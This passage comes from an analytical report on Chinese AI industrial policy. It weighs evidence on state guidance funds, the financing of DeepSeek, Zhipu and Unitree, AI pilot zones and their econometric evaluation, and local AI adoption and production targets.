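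Cheng and colleagues conclude that government venture capital does more for innovation than subsidies. The evidence suggests that something improved in these cities, but the funds may not have been responsible, because the reform also cut subsidies and restricted borrowing. If subsidies had been keeping weak firms alive or paying for trivial patents, the subsidy cuts alone could have raised average patent quality. The study's design cannot separate the effect of the funds from that of the rest of the reform. The study also covers every industry, so its findings might not hold for AI.

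*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) gives a less favourable view of funds. It uses large language models to sort government documents by industry and by 21 kinds of policy tool, then matches the results to companies' tax and registration records. When a city adopted a supportive policy for an industry, firms in that industry received about 6% more in subsidies, paid an effective tax rate about 5 percentage points lower, and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have long-term debt. More firms entered the industry, but productivity rose only briefly.

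Results varied widely by policy tool. Support for research and development had the strongest link to productivity. Industrial funds had no significant link to productivity and only a mild one to the entry of new firms. But Fang and colleagues counted "equity support" as a separate tool, and it was linked to higher productivity. Because guidance funds buy equity, a document describing one might be classified under either industrial funds or equity support.

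This study also measures what governments wrote, which may differ from what they spent. A city that announces a fund and never finances it looks the same in the documents as one that invests billions. If many funds were as inactive as Guiyang's, we would expect a weak average result even if the active funds did some good. The link between tools and productivity is also only a correlation, because cities choose their tools to suit the industries they want to support.

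### Which fund managers take state money

The quality of a guidance fund's investments depends heavily on the managers it can hire. Colonnelli, Li and Liu studied this in a 2019 field experiment with Zero2IPO, which helps fund managers find investors (*Investing with the Government*, 2023). The "firms" in Cheng and colleagues' summary of the experiment are firms that manage venture and private equity funds, not start-ups.

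Each of 688 leading fund managers rated 20 profiles of hypothetical limited partners. The researchers randomly varied details such as the investor's size, headquarters and ties to government. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors. The response rate was 43%, which is high for a survey of senior financiers.

On average, the managers were less interested in an investor with government ties. The dislike came entirely from private managers and was strongest among those with the best results and those focused on newer technology industries. State-owned managers were indifferent. In follow-up surveys, managers mainly complained about political interference in investment decisions.

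Because the researchers assigned government ties at random, this is the strongest causal evidence in any of these studies. But it only measures what managers wanted and doesn't show how their funds performed. The managers disliked central agencies most and were neutral or slightly positive about local governments, which can help young companies with permits and tax breaks. Most guidance funds are local, so the average result overstates how much managers dislike them.

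The experiment also took place before state money became so dominant. Managers may now have to accept state investors even if they dislike them as much as before.

Wei and colleagues' interviews also suggest that guidance funds tend to attract weaker managers. An executive at a leading venture capital firm said that top firms could raise plenty of money elsewhere and regarded government contributions as small. Weaker firms were keener to work with guidance funds but less able to raise the rest of the money. Colonnelli and colleagues' investment data fit this account. Government investors put a disproportionate share of their money with government-owned managers, who performed worse than private ones.

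These findings give reason to doubt that guidance funds get the best available managers. They are compatible with the rapid software growth that Beraja and colleagues found, because a second-tier manager can still choose companies that grow, especially in a province where no private fund is looking for investments.

### Does state money attract private money?

Officials hope that each yuan of public money will attract more from private investors. Private investors could add money when a guidance fund raises its capital or later, when a company raises money. The evidence for these two stages is very different.

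Guidance funds have a poor record at the first stage, attracting private capital. Wei and colleagues report that auditors examined 235 funds in 16 provinces in 2016 and found that private capital made up only 15% of the money raised. The state's large share of new venture money in 2024 also suggests that the funds attract little private capital, although that share partly reflects other investors leaving.

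The results for companies look better. Beraja and colleagues found 4,115 AI firms that had both government and private venture money. The government had invested first in about 71% of those founded after 2010. They suggest that a government investment is a useful signal to private investors if officials know which technologies future policy will favour.

The order of investment is good evidence that government funds often invest early, but much weaker evidence that private investors follow because of them. The 71% figure excludes companies that received government money but never attracted a private fund. Among 6,679 AI firms whose first venture money came from the government, 53% later received private money. Government funds might also choose companies that private investors were about to back anyway.

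Indirect investment also complicates the count. Only about a fifth of the government funds' AI deals were direct. In the rest, the money went through another fund, and a private manager may have chosen the company. Some "government first" cases could therefore involve a private manager investing partly public money.

The economists found that companies that received direct money from their hometown government were 21 percentage points more likely to attract private money later than companies that received indirect money from a government fund based elsewhere. The gap was 23 points for companies with weaker software records and 14 points for those with stronger ones. This is consistent with private investors treating the government's choice as information, since they should rely on it most when they have little else to go on.

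It could also mean that private investors want the contracts and protection that come with a city's backing, as Beraja and colleagues acknowledge. Those benefits would make the company a safer investment without improving the company itself.

Cheng and colleagues compared whole cities, which partly avoids the problem of funds picking individual companies for their promise. They estimate that a city with twice the pre-reform subsidy rate had about 28% more private venture investments after the reform. The rise included deals that involved no government fund, which counts against the fear that government funds simply took deals from private ones in the same city.

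The attraction was stronger, however, in cities where government and private funds had often invested together before the reform, and in cities where private investors were already active. These differences are only borderline significant, but the economists found no clear effect in cities with neither advantage. State money may therefore do least to attract private investors in the poor provinces, where Beraja and colleagues' evidence suggests it is most needed.

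City comparisons also cannot rule out that private investors moved their money from other cities. Some of the money counted as private may have come from public sources. Cheng and colleagues classified funds by their largest ultimate owners, using a threshold of 25%, so a fund in which five cities each hold 20% could count as private.

Government money probably attracts some private money to particular companies and cities, but no study shows that it has increased private investment in Chinese AI as a whole.

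### DeepSeek, Zhipu and Unitree

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company, grew without a guidance fund among its shareholders. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, long after its models had become famous. Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, reports that this first round raised more than 50 billion yuan and valued the company at over $50 billion.

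*DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang put in a controlling share of that money himself, and that the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the top outside backers. Founders with less money of their own often have to accept investors' deadlines. By contrast, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang could repeatedly tell investors he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

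By late 2026 DeepSeek was no longer purely private. It raised nearly another $16 billion in October, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* (2026) reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Company records from November list two state-owned telecoms operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the investors in the partnership DeepSeek used for the round, alongside Tencent, CATL and several venture capital firms. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) notes that DeepSeek had not released details. The list of investors does not show how much influence the state investors have, but they clearly invested after the company had succeeded.

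Investment companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, a model developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, in 2025. Zhipu already had private backers such as Alibaba and Tencent. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which brought in new shareholders, so the earlier rounds are a poor guide to how much of the company those cities own in late 2026.

Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, falls between the two. According to Wang, it started in 2016 with a modest first investment and stayed fairly obscure for years. After MIIT named humanoid robots a priority in November 2023, Unitree raised nearly 1 billion yuan from investors including Shenzhen Capital Group, the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund and the private company Meituan. State funds from Beijing and Shanghai joined later, as did Tencent, Alibaba and the carmaker Geely. Unitree then applied to list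 in Shanghai at a target valuation of 42 billion yuan, so its ownership may have changed again since Wang wrote.

Unitree was seven years old when it received large state investments. State funds helped it expand after others had taken the earliest risk, which matches Cheng and colleagues' finding that government funds prefer more mature companies. DeepSeek's state investors came even later. Neither company fits the pattern Beraja and colleagues found to be common, in which the government picks out an unknown start-up and private investors follow.

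### What would have happened without the funds?

DeepSeek shows that a Chinese company could become a leading AI company without equity investment from a guidance fund, but not that the funds are unnecessary. Its founder owned a profitable hedge fund, which very few founders do, and a researcher with the same ideas but no money might have needed a state investor. DeepSeek may also have benefited indirectly from public spending on universities, chips or other companies. CATL, one of DeepSeek's main backers, had received guidance-fund money, according to Wei and colleagues.

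Without state money, Unitree would most likely have raised more from private investors. Tencent, Alibaba, Geely and Meituan all wanted shares, and they probably wouldn't have left the company without funds. State investors may have helped it expand faster or on better terms, or they may have raised its valuation without changing what it built. Unitree's success doesn't show which of these effects state money had.

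State money could have mattered more for Zhipu, because Chinese venture fundraising was very weak when the cities invested. Private investors had backed the company in easier times, but they might not have provided the same sums in 2025. Guidance funds therefore probably matter more when other funding is scarce. In 2017, foreign and private investors were competing for Chinese technology companies, so a state fund would often have backed something that others would have financed anyway. A company that lost a state investor in 2024 had far fewer alternatives. Most of the investments in Beraja and colleagues' data come from the earlier period, so their study may understate how much the funds matter now.

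Wang goes further and argues that state funding has produced advances in parts of the AI industry that would not have happened otherwise. This is plausible for humanoid robots, where a surge of investment followed an official signal. But Wang does not compare the favoured fields with similar ones that the state ignored, and investment in humanoid robots also rose outside China in the same years. Wang also argues that a lack of funding is not holding Chinese AI companies back. If that is right, an extra state fund should make little difference, unless funding is plentiful only because the state already supplies so much of it.

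All three companies also succeeded, which is why people write about them. Companies that took state money and failed attract much less attention. Wang reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered in two years, which is only about 6% of the 1.4 million that Beraja and colleagues counted. Nobody has published how many of the 80,000 had state investors. A list of guidance funds' failed investments, with the amounts lost, would be more useful for judging the funds' choices than another example of a successful company.

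A fairer test would compare companies that narrowly received state money with similar ones that narrowly missed it. Xiamen, for example, already ranks the investment firms that apply for its money. If the city published its rankings, including the firms it rejected, researchers could compare companies backed by the lowest-ranked firm it accepted with those backed by the highest-ranked firm it rejected.

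## Do AI pilot zones change what companies do?

After the central government names a city as an AI pilot zone, listed companies there write much more about AI in their annual reports. They also seem to hire more AI staff and obtain slightly more AI patents. It is hard to say how much of this the zones caused, because the government chose cities where AI was already strong. But zones are easier to study than guidance funds, because the chosen cities and their approval dates are public.

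### Three schemes

China's Ministry of Science and Technology runs the pilot zone scheme that researchers have studied most. Its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) set a goal of about 20 zones by 2023. According to *The timeline and key priorities for establishing China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, the ministry had named 18 by November 2021: seven in 2019, six in 2020 and five in 2021. All are cities except Deqing, a county in Zhejiang province.

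To qualify, a city needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan and related industries worth more than 20 billion. It also needed AI research institutes, data centres, an AI development plan and special funds for AI. In principle, it had to have a national high-tech zone or a similar older designation. The city wrote a plan for its zone, the province reviewed it, and a panel of experts assessed it for the ministry.

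The ministry promised the chosen cities support "through policies and resources" but did not say how much, and it told local governments to increase their own spending. In return, a city had to demonstrate uses of AI, build computing and data infrastructure, and try out new policies on matters such as data access and recruitment. It also had to run long-term "social experiments" to record how AI affects jobs and incomes. Each December it had to report to the ministry, and it was expected to propose measures that other places could copy. The guidelines set no date for judging the results and no penalty for poor ones. The revised *Guidelines* (2020) put more weight on solving major problems in AI research and commercialisation.

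MIIT runs a separate scheme for applying AI in industry, which began with Shanghai in May 2019. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* lists nine cities in the first three batches: Shanghai, Jinan, Qingdao, Shenzhen, Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Chengdu. Changsha followed in 2022. In its approval letter, MIIT cited the city's industrial base and infrastructure and asked it to develop further as a hub for AI computing, according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *MIIT Approves Changsha to Establish National AI Innovation and Application Pilot Zone* (2022). All ten cities except Qingdao are also on the science ministry's list.

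The newest scheme sets up national bases where companies can test industrial AI before they install it. *How artificial intelligence empowers the strengthening, optimization, and expansion* (Ji, Liu and Ma, 2026) gives an example of the problem these bases should solve. A glassmaker in Shandong province spent 20 to 30 million yuan per production line on AI cameras to find defects. Reflections from the glass caused the system to misjudge more than 12% of cases, and the company ended up needing more manual inspection.

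Construction began in June 2026 on a base in Jinan that is meant to catch such failures early. GMT8 Press' *National artificial intelligence test base landed in Jinan* (2026) describes a simulation workshop, computing pool and industrial dataset that companies can share instead of building their own test lines. The NDRC has also backed bases in manufacturing, healthcare and transport, according to Liu's *Multiple regions across the country launch construction of national AI application pilot*.

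Under the central guidelines of October 2026, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动*, the location of bases should depend on local conditions and each industry's needs. The guidelines set no numerical threshold like the one for the science ministry's zones.

A base's main obligation is to attract companies and help them get products into use. GMT8 Press' *National level electricity artificial intelligence pilot base welcomes the first batch* (2026) reports that the electricity base in Guangzhou planned to bring in 30 companies during 2026, with Huawei, ZTE and Baidu among the first. The company that runs the mobile device base in Dongguan invited businesses, universities and research institutes to apply for 26 projects, including AI phones and drones. But its call, *国家人工智能应用中试基地（移动终端方向）2026年“揭榜挂帅”项目公告* (2026), does not promise applicants a contract. The bases are too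 new for anyone to have measured their effect, and the studies below all concern the two zone schemes.

### How to estimate a zone's effect

Most studies of the zones use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places that got a policy with the change in places that did not. Suppose companies in the average pilot city and the average other city obtained these numbers of AI patents a year:

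| | Before the zones | After the zones | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot cities | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| Other cities | 80 | 120 | +40 |

The estimate assumes that, without the zones, patents in the pilot cities would have changed by as much as they did in other cities. Subtracting the change in other cities gives an estimated effect of 20 patents. But if patents had already risen by 15 more in the pilot cities than in other cities over an equally long period before the zones, the zones could account for only 5 of the 20.

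The answer also depends on whether the change is measured in absolute or proportional terms. Patents grew by 60% in the pilot cities and 50% elsewhere, so pilot cities ended up with only about 7% more patents than they would have had at the other cities' growth rate. Most studies use logarithms, which measure this proportional difference.

With many cities and years, researchers estimate the effect with an equation. *The Impact of Industrial Zone* (2023), which applies the method to China's 173 national high-tech zones, uses the standard form:

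outcome = city effect + year effect + δ × zone + other factors + random error

The city effect removes lasting differences between cities, such as Beijing's better universities, and the year effect removes changes that affect every city equally, such as a national boom. "Zone" is 1 once a city has the policy and 0 otherwise, so δ is the estimated effect of the policy.

Neither adjustment removes a gap that was already widening before the policy, so researchers check whether the two groups were moving in parallel until then. Passing the check is reassuring but doesn't prove that they were, because if patent numbers vary by 20 a year, a steady drift of a few patents could easily go unnoticed.

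### More talk about AI, and a little more activity

Lin (2026), in *Enhancing Enterprise Artificial Intelligence Technology via Innovation-Driven Policies*, studied the science ministry's zones using 34,058 yearly records of listed companies from 2015 to 2023. Lin mainly measured how often a company's annual report used any of 71 terms, including "machine learning", "cloud computing" and "self-driving". Lin's estimate implies that companies in the zones used these terms about 48% more than they otherwise would have. Their AI patents rose by only about 4%.

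If local officials are looking for AI companies to support, a company has good reason to add "artificial intelligence" to its annual report, and it can do so without changing anything else. The patent result is therefore probably a better measure of what companies did. Terms for uses of AI, such as smart healthcare, rose by only about 5%, even though the ministry had listed "application-driven" first among its principles for the zones. Lin suggests that companies invested in core technology first because applications depend on whether a market is ready.

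Lin used double machine learning instead of ordinary difference-in-differences. In this method, an algorithm uses a company's characteristics to predict both the outcome and whether the company is in a zone, and the researcher then compares what the predictions leave unexplained. The estimated rise in AI terms depended heavily on the algorithm. It was 9% with one and 95% with another, and the 48% came from a third. All three estimates are positive and statistically significant, but they vary so much that they give little idea of the size of the effect.

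Lin reports no test of earlier trends and overstates the method's strengths by arguing that it avoids the strict assumptions of difference-in-differences. The algorithm can only adjust for the data it is given, and Lin's eight control variables describe companies (their age, size, debt and so on) but not the cities around them. If AI was already spreading faster in Hangzhou than in smaller cities, these controls would miss much of the difference.

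Ji and colleagues' study is stronger on this point. It covers 40,409 yearly records of listed non-financial companies from 2010 to 2024. Its main outcome, which they call capacity utilisation, compares a company's revenue with the most it could be expected to earn from its assets and workforce. Capacity utilisation rose by 0.72 percentage points in the zones, from an average of about 69%.

Ji and colleagues also found roughly 18% more recruitment for AI jobs and 11% more AI patent applications, using smaller samples. The patent result is larger than Lin's, but Lin counted only granted patents, not all applications. Together, the two studies suggest that any effect of the zones on companies' AI work was modest.

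The gain in capacity utilisation was 1.12 points at private companies. At state-owned companies it was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits better with zones that work through incentives than through party control, since large state companies, whose managers the party appoints, might have been expected to respond first to party control. The result would also fit if private technology companies in these cities were growing quickly for other reasons.

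Ji and colleagues report that, before the policy, companies in the future zones followed similar trends to companies elsewhere. They also assigned zone status to randomly chosen companies 500 times and say that the fake zones rarely produced an effect as large as the real one. But they left the results of both checks out of the article and offer them only on request. The random test also only checks whether the effect could be due to chance. It can't rule out that the effect comes from other advantages of cities with real zones, such as Beijing and Shenzhen, because a random group of companies doesn't share those advantages.

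Two other studies measure broader outcomes. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Policy Empower New Quality Productive Forces?* (Luo and Wu, 2026) estimates that the zones raised a city-level index of "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth led by advanced technology, by at least 5.84%. *城市数智化发展与企业新质生产力* (Ren and He, 2025) finds a positive effect on a similar measure for 2,860 listed companies from 2016 to 2022. These indices combine many indicators, so a higher score doesn't show what a company or city did differently.

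### How much did the zones cause?

The most serious problem is that strong cities were chosen as pilot zones. Lin divided the sample into central cities (provincial capitals and others of high administrative rank) and the rest. The rise in AI terms was about 17% in central cities and 39% in the others. Both figures are below the 48% for all cities together, which suggests that the headline result partly reflects a widening gap between big and small cities. The 39% is also fragile because it depends on only two zones, Suzhou and the county of Deqing.

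Lin offers several replies. The estimate barely changed when Lin dropped nine provinces and province-level cities, including rich ones such as Beijing and Shanghai and poor ones such as Tibet and Gansu. It fell only to about 43% when Lin adjusted for each province's year-to-year changes. The second test is useful because it mostly compares companies within a province. But it still compares companies in Hangzhou with those in smaller Zhejiang cities, and we would expect Hangzhou to be ahead anyway. Cities that applied and lost would be a better comparison group, but the ministry's guidelines provide only for announcing the winners.

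Lin also tried an instrumental variable, a stand-in for zone status that should be unrelated to why the ministry chose a city. Lin built it by multiplying the ruggedness of the city's terrain by zone status itself. The variable therefore still depends on the ministry's choice of cities, so the test does little to answer the objection.

Another problem is that the zones overlap with other policies. In its 2020 plan for the zone, Chongqing's government said it would coordinate the work with a national digital-economy pilot zone in the same city. Lin adjusted for that digital-economy scheme and for another on big data, which reduced the estimated rise in AI terms from 48% to about 37%. Lin did not adjust for MIIT's zones, although half of the science ministry's 18 places also have one. The 37% may therefore include the effects of both ministries' schemes.

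Money may also explain part of the effect, since Ren and He found that the zones worked partly by increasing government subsidies for digital technology. Drawing out local money was one of the zones' purposes, so this doesn't mean they failed. But a city might have achieved the same result by paying the subsidies without being named a pilot zone. Neither Lin nor Ji and colleagues compare the gains with what the cities spent.

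Subsidies also make patent counts less reliable, because companies may file trivial patents to collect a reward. *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation* tested this for environmental patents and found that MIIT's zones reduced the share of low-value ones. VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China* describes a study that used share price movements when patents were granted and found that investors put a premium on AI patents. These results are evidence against the patents being mostly worthless, but neither study measured the quality of the extra AI patents in the science ministry's zones.

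The zones might also have drawn companies and engineers away from nearby cities. That would inflate the estimate, because each move would count both as a gain for the pilot city and as a loss for its comparison city. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Research on the Supply Chain Spillover Effect of Artificial Intelligence*, offer some evidence against this, finding that companies supplying customers in the zones also produced more digital innovation. If some of those suppliers are in cities without zones, comparing pilot cities with other cities might even understate the zones' benefit. But a supplier in one city can gain while a competitor in another loses its best staff, so the net effect on the country remains unknown.

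A more basic problem is that Ji and colleagues assigned companies to zones by registered address, but a manufacturer registered in Shenzhen may have most of its factories elsewhere. They also count a city as a zone from the start of the year it was approved, as does Lin, so Harbin, approved in November 2021, counts from that January. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* uses a more sensible rule for MIIT's zones, counting those approved in the second half of a year from the next year.

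Researchers have used the same few cities and dates to study many different outcomes. They have credited the zones with lowering the risk of share-price crashes and, in Peng and Cai's *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience* (2026), with making cities more resilient. Others have used the zones to study food supply and youth entrepreneurship. The zones may have had some of these effects, but the same pattern would appear if rich, well-run cities were improving on many measures at once. The share-price study also dates all 18 zones to 2019 and 2020, although five date from 2021.

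Studies that found no effect may never have reached a journal. More tests on the data from published studies cannot rule this out. A full list of the outcomes researchers tried, including those that showed no effect, would help more than another positive result.

The zones probably encouraged companies to present themselves as AI businesses, and they may have led to a little more hiring and patenting. The evidence for a large effect on what companies do is weak.

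### Suzhou's zone

Suzhou, a rich manufacturing city near Shanghai, joined the science ministry's scheme on 24 March 2021. Three weeks later the city government issued its plan for the zone. Its goals for 2023 were to make Suzhou an internationally influential centre of the AI industry, a showcase for AI in manufacturing, a leader in policy trials and a site for social experiments. The science ministry asked the city to concentrate on industrial robots, equipment manufacturing and the use of machine learning in factories.

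The city presented this as a "Suzhou model" for other large and medium-sized cities. Suzhou was a better model than Beijing or Shanghai because its strength was its factories, which many Chinese cities also have, although few on the same scale. Few places can match the universities and large technology companies of Beijing and Shanghai.

The science ministry tried to spread lessons from the zones. In August 2022 it launched ten national demonstration uses of AI, including smart factories, supply chains, ports, farms and self-driving vehicles. Xinhua reported that the programme would rely mainly on the pilot zones, which could recommend projects for the ministry to select and publicise. The science ministry and several others also issued the *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation*, which directed local governments across the country to provide computing power, data, talent and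 capital for new uses of AI.

Suzhou was more likely following the ministry's priorities than shaping them when it promoted AI in factories. Manufacturing was already the first field on the ministry's list of suggested demonstrations in 2019, two years before Suzhou joined. Better evidence that Beijing learned from Suzhou would be a central policy that adopted a specific measure, such as a rule on sharing factory data, after the city had tested it.

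The central government is still using the pilot model. On 2 December 2026, the housing ministry and other authorities released guidelines on AI in city management, and the ministry promised new testing facilities and pilot cities (Xinhua, *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI*, 2026). About 21% of the industrial-policy documents that Fang and colleagues analysed encourage pilots of some kind.

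Their data show that pilots can spread useful methods. Richer regions tend to try new policy tools first, and other regions and higher levels of government adopt them later. Copying a pioneer's choice of industry works much less well and is sometimes counterproductive, partly because followers choose industries and tools that suit them poorly. A city with few factories could therefore borrow Suzhou's way of running trials but would probably gain little from copying its focus on industrial robots.

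## What do AI targets make local officials do?

AI targets mostly lead local officials to plan and fund things they can count, such as device factories, industry models and demonstration projects. The State Council set national targets for how widely people and companies use AI, but did not explain how to measure that use. No public rule appears to punish officials whose cities fall short. Officials who copied their neighbours' projects have run little risk so far, although Beijing threatened in October 2026 to change that.

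### What counts as adoption?

The State Council set the targets in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, the August 2025 document that launched AI Plus. The adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Terminals are devices, which in Geopolitechs' translation include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart homes and wearables. Agents are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

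The State Council did not say what its 70% target for 2027 is a percentage of. Geopolitechs took it to mean a share of China's people, but it could also be a share of households, companies or devices sold. Suppose that 80% of adults in a city own a phone with some AI function, 45% use an AI assistant every week, and 15% of companies use an AI agent. By the first measure, the city has already met the target. By the second it is about two-thirds of the way there, and by the third about a fifth.

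The long list of devices makes the target easier to meet. As people replace old phones with ones that have AI functions, ownership will rise even if officials do nothing. China Electronics News (2025), an industry newspaper, still described passing 70% by 2027 as an optimistic estimate.

It is also unclear who will collect the figures. Chongqing, a huge south-western city with the rank of a province, has published more detail than most. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) lists 13 indicators for AI. For most, it gives a 2025 figure and a 2030 goal, such as 392 AI companies rising to 1,000. For adoption, it gives a goal of 90% but no 2025 figure. The city promises to set up a system to monitor key AI indicators, following national arrangements.

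The Chongqing government's plan dates from 31 July 2026. Seven months earlier, in *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the government had promised to pass 70% by 2026. It had less than half a year left to reach that target, and it had published neither a starting point nor a method of measurement.

### From using AI to making it

Provinces and cities have responded to AI Plus by setting their own numerical targets. Some repeated the national targets, as Fujian did according to GMT8 Press' *Fujian* (2025). Chongqing raised them. Others added targets for industry, as in the Hunan Provincial People's Government's *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025) and the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026—2027年）* (2025). China Electronics News (2026) reports similar goals for Zhejiang and Shandong.

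| Place | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Fujian | Adoption above 70%, then 90% | 2027, 2030 |
| Chongqing | Adoption above 70%, then 80%, then 90% | 2026, 2027, 2030 |
| Hunan | AI industry above 120 billion yuan, about 50 industry models and about 200 typical applications | 2027 |
| Shanghai | Smart-device industry above 300 billion yuan, with at least 10 million each of AI computers, AI phones and other new AI devices | 2027 |
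| Zhejiang | AI-device revenue above 500 billion yuan | 2027 |
| Shandong | AI-device revenue of about 400 billion yuan | 2026 |

Shanghai's commission wrote its plan expressly to carry out AI Plus, but the plan turns a national goal for using AI devices into a local goal for making them. Progress on one goal may not advance the other. A phone made in Shanghai helps the city meet its target even if it is sold in Brazil and adds nothing to adoption in China. When a clinic in Hunan starts using software from Beijing, adoption rises but Hunan's AI industry gains little.

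Officials have good reasons to prefer the production target. Factories report revenue, pay local taxes and employ local people, while a survey of how many residents use an AI assistant does none of this. Each province's figure may be reasonable on its own. But Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong together are aiming for about 1.2 trillion yuan of AI devices, though their definitions and deadlines differ a little, and no provincial planner has to consider whether there will be enough buyers for the total.

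Officials could meet some of the other targets by relabelling what they already have. Chongqing wants to increase its high-quality datasets from 85 to 5,000 by 2030 and its showcase "AI Plus" applications from 30 to 200. A department under pressure could divide one dataset into ten, or add a chatbot to an existing service and call it an AI application. Central ministries also set such targets. A central plan for factories, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes a goal of selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises".

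### Does missing a target cost anyone a promotion?

Superiors probably don't judge local officials on the AI adoption rate itself. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the German research institute MERICS, calls the national targets "aspirational goals rather than actionable KPIs", meaning that superiors could not use them to assess an official's performance. She reads them as signals to party officials and companies about where Beijing wants them to direct their efforts.

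Chongqing's own plan supports this reading. Chinese planners distinguish binding targets, which the government has to meet, from expected ones, which depend mainly on companies and markets. Chongqing marks adoption as expected. Only two of the 13 indicators are binding, and both concern content: illegal information may make up no more than 5% of training data, and at least 90% of what models generate must pass an overall check. So the city has put its growth figures on a softer footing than its content rules, which is the opposite of what we might expect from a government in a hurry to grow. (These two also lack a 2025 figure, so "binding" may mean less than it sounds.)

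The targets still have some force. In its December 2025 plan, Chongqing named the departments responsible for each task and put the executive vice-mayor in charge of coordinating them. Those departments will have to report some progress, even if nobody measures adoption.

The same plan changes how the city assesses its state-owned companies. When a company books AI spending as research, assessors count that spending as profit. A company that spends 20 million yuan on AI research and reports a profit of 80 million is assessed as if it had earned 100 million. Managers can therefore spend on AI without hurting their assessments, even if their staff never use the result.

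Arcesati's reading is therefore compatible with the local plans. Nobody seems to enforce the 70% target, but officials and managers answer for the tasks and budgets that local governments have set up to pursue it. These tasks and budgets reward activity much more than use. Arcesati suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a better measure of success than the number of robots installed, but none of the targets in the table comes close to measuring output per worker.

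### How a signal becomes a crowd

Leia Wang writes that when the central government sets a priority, provinces and cities rewrite the mandates of their guidance funds to show political loyalty. Private investors then shift their portfolios to follow, and founders start companies in the favoured field. Investing in such a field is fairly safe because its companies can expect more state money later.

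Humanoid robots are a good example. Soon after MIIT made them a priority, provinces and cities issued their own action plans and set up dedicated funds. Within two years, more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese start-ups in robotics and other "embodied" AI closed 610 funding rounds worth about 50 billion yuan.

Large language models are a weaker example of the same thing, although Leia Wang treats both as concentrated bets. China had at least 130 of them by mid-2023, about 40% of the world total. But Chinese companies, like companies everywhere, rushed to build them after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they didn't need a signal from Beijing to start. State money and local encouragement may have kept more of the Chinese developers going for longer, but they can't explain why so many started.

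The best measurement of crowding comes from outside AI, in the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese term for businesses built around drones, air taxis and small aircraft. *不能一哄而上，国家发改委再发声* (2026), an article in the business news outlet Yicai, reports a study by Yicai's urban research institute of 291 city plans for 2026 to 2030. Of these plans, 257 (88%) named this industry as one to develop, compared with 23 cities in the previous round of five-year plans.

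The 257 cities cannot all have discovered the same local advantage in five years. Most were presumably following Beijing, which began promoting the industry during that time. But the study counts words in plans, and a city can name an industry without spending money on it. Some of these cities will do nothing more about drones, and others may have good reason to try them, such as supplying mountain villages. The count therefore shows how uniformly cities respond to a signal from Beijing, but it doesn't measure how much money they waste.

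Nobody seems to have published an equivalent count for AI. The closest substitute is the judgement of Wang Yiming, a former deputy head of the State Council's research centre, who considered local plans and government reports from 2026 in *因地制宜发展新质生产力* (2026). He lists AI, intelligent robots and chips among the fields that local governments are crowding into. He thinks their enthusiasm for investing has shifted from traditional industries and infrastructure to new ones.

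Xiao Hongwei of the State Information Center, which belongs to the NDRC, takes a more favourable view. In Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026), Xiao argues that regions are using their different strengths to complement one another. Anhui makes chips, Hubei has an optical industry, and Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer clean energy for computing. The leading regions, Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, develop the technology.

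The industries that Xinhua describes in Anhui and Hubei are real and quite different from each other. But they are mostly existing strengths, whereas Wang Yiming's complaint is about what local governments plan to build next. Even the Xinhua article mentions that Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all aim to be globally competitive in AI. Leia Wang also thinks that regions specialise less than they used to. If she is right, the damage could be considerable, because Fang and colleagues found that copying a pioneer's choice of industry works poorly.

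### Is the waste worth it?

Leia Wang defends this system, arguing that overcapacity ruins investors but also forces companies to cut prices and improve their products, which spreads the technology quickly. A few strong companies survive, and the crowded home market drives them to look for customers abroad. She concludes that the system is inefficient at producing returns for investors but has so far been remarkably effective at building an industry.

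She reports that competition among Chinese language models cut the price of using them through an API (a paid connection for other software) by more than 90%. She also reports that models on China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024.

Crowding can't fully explain the fall in prices, because they also fell steeply outside China as chips and software improved. In China, DeepSeek set off much of the price-cutting in 2024 with its cheap models, and no guidance fund owned shares in it. State-backed rivals may have pushed prices down further, but nobody has estimated by how much. Arcesati's point about productivity applies here too, since a company can use five times as many tokens without getting five times as much done.

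A better defence, to my mind absent from the debate so far, would start from uncertainty.

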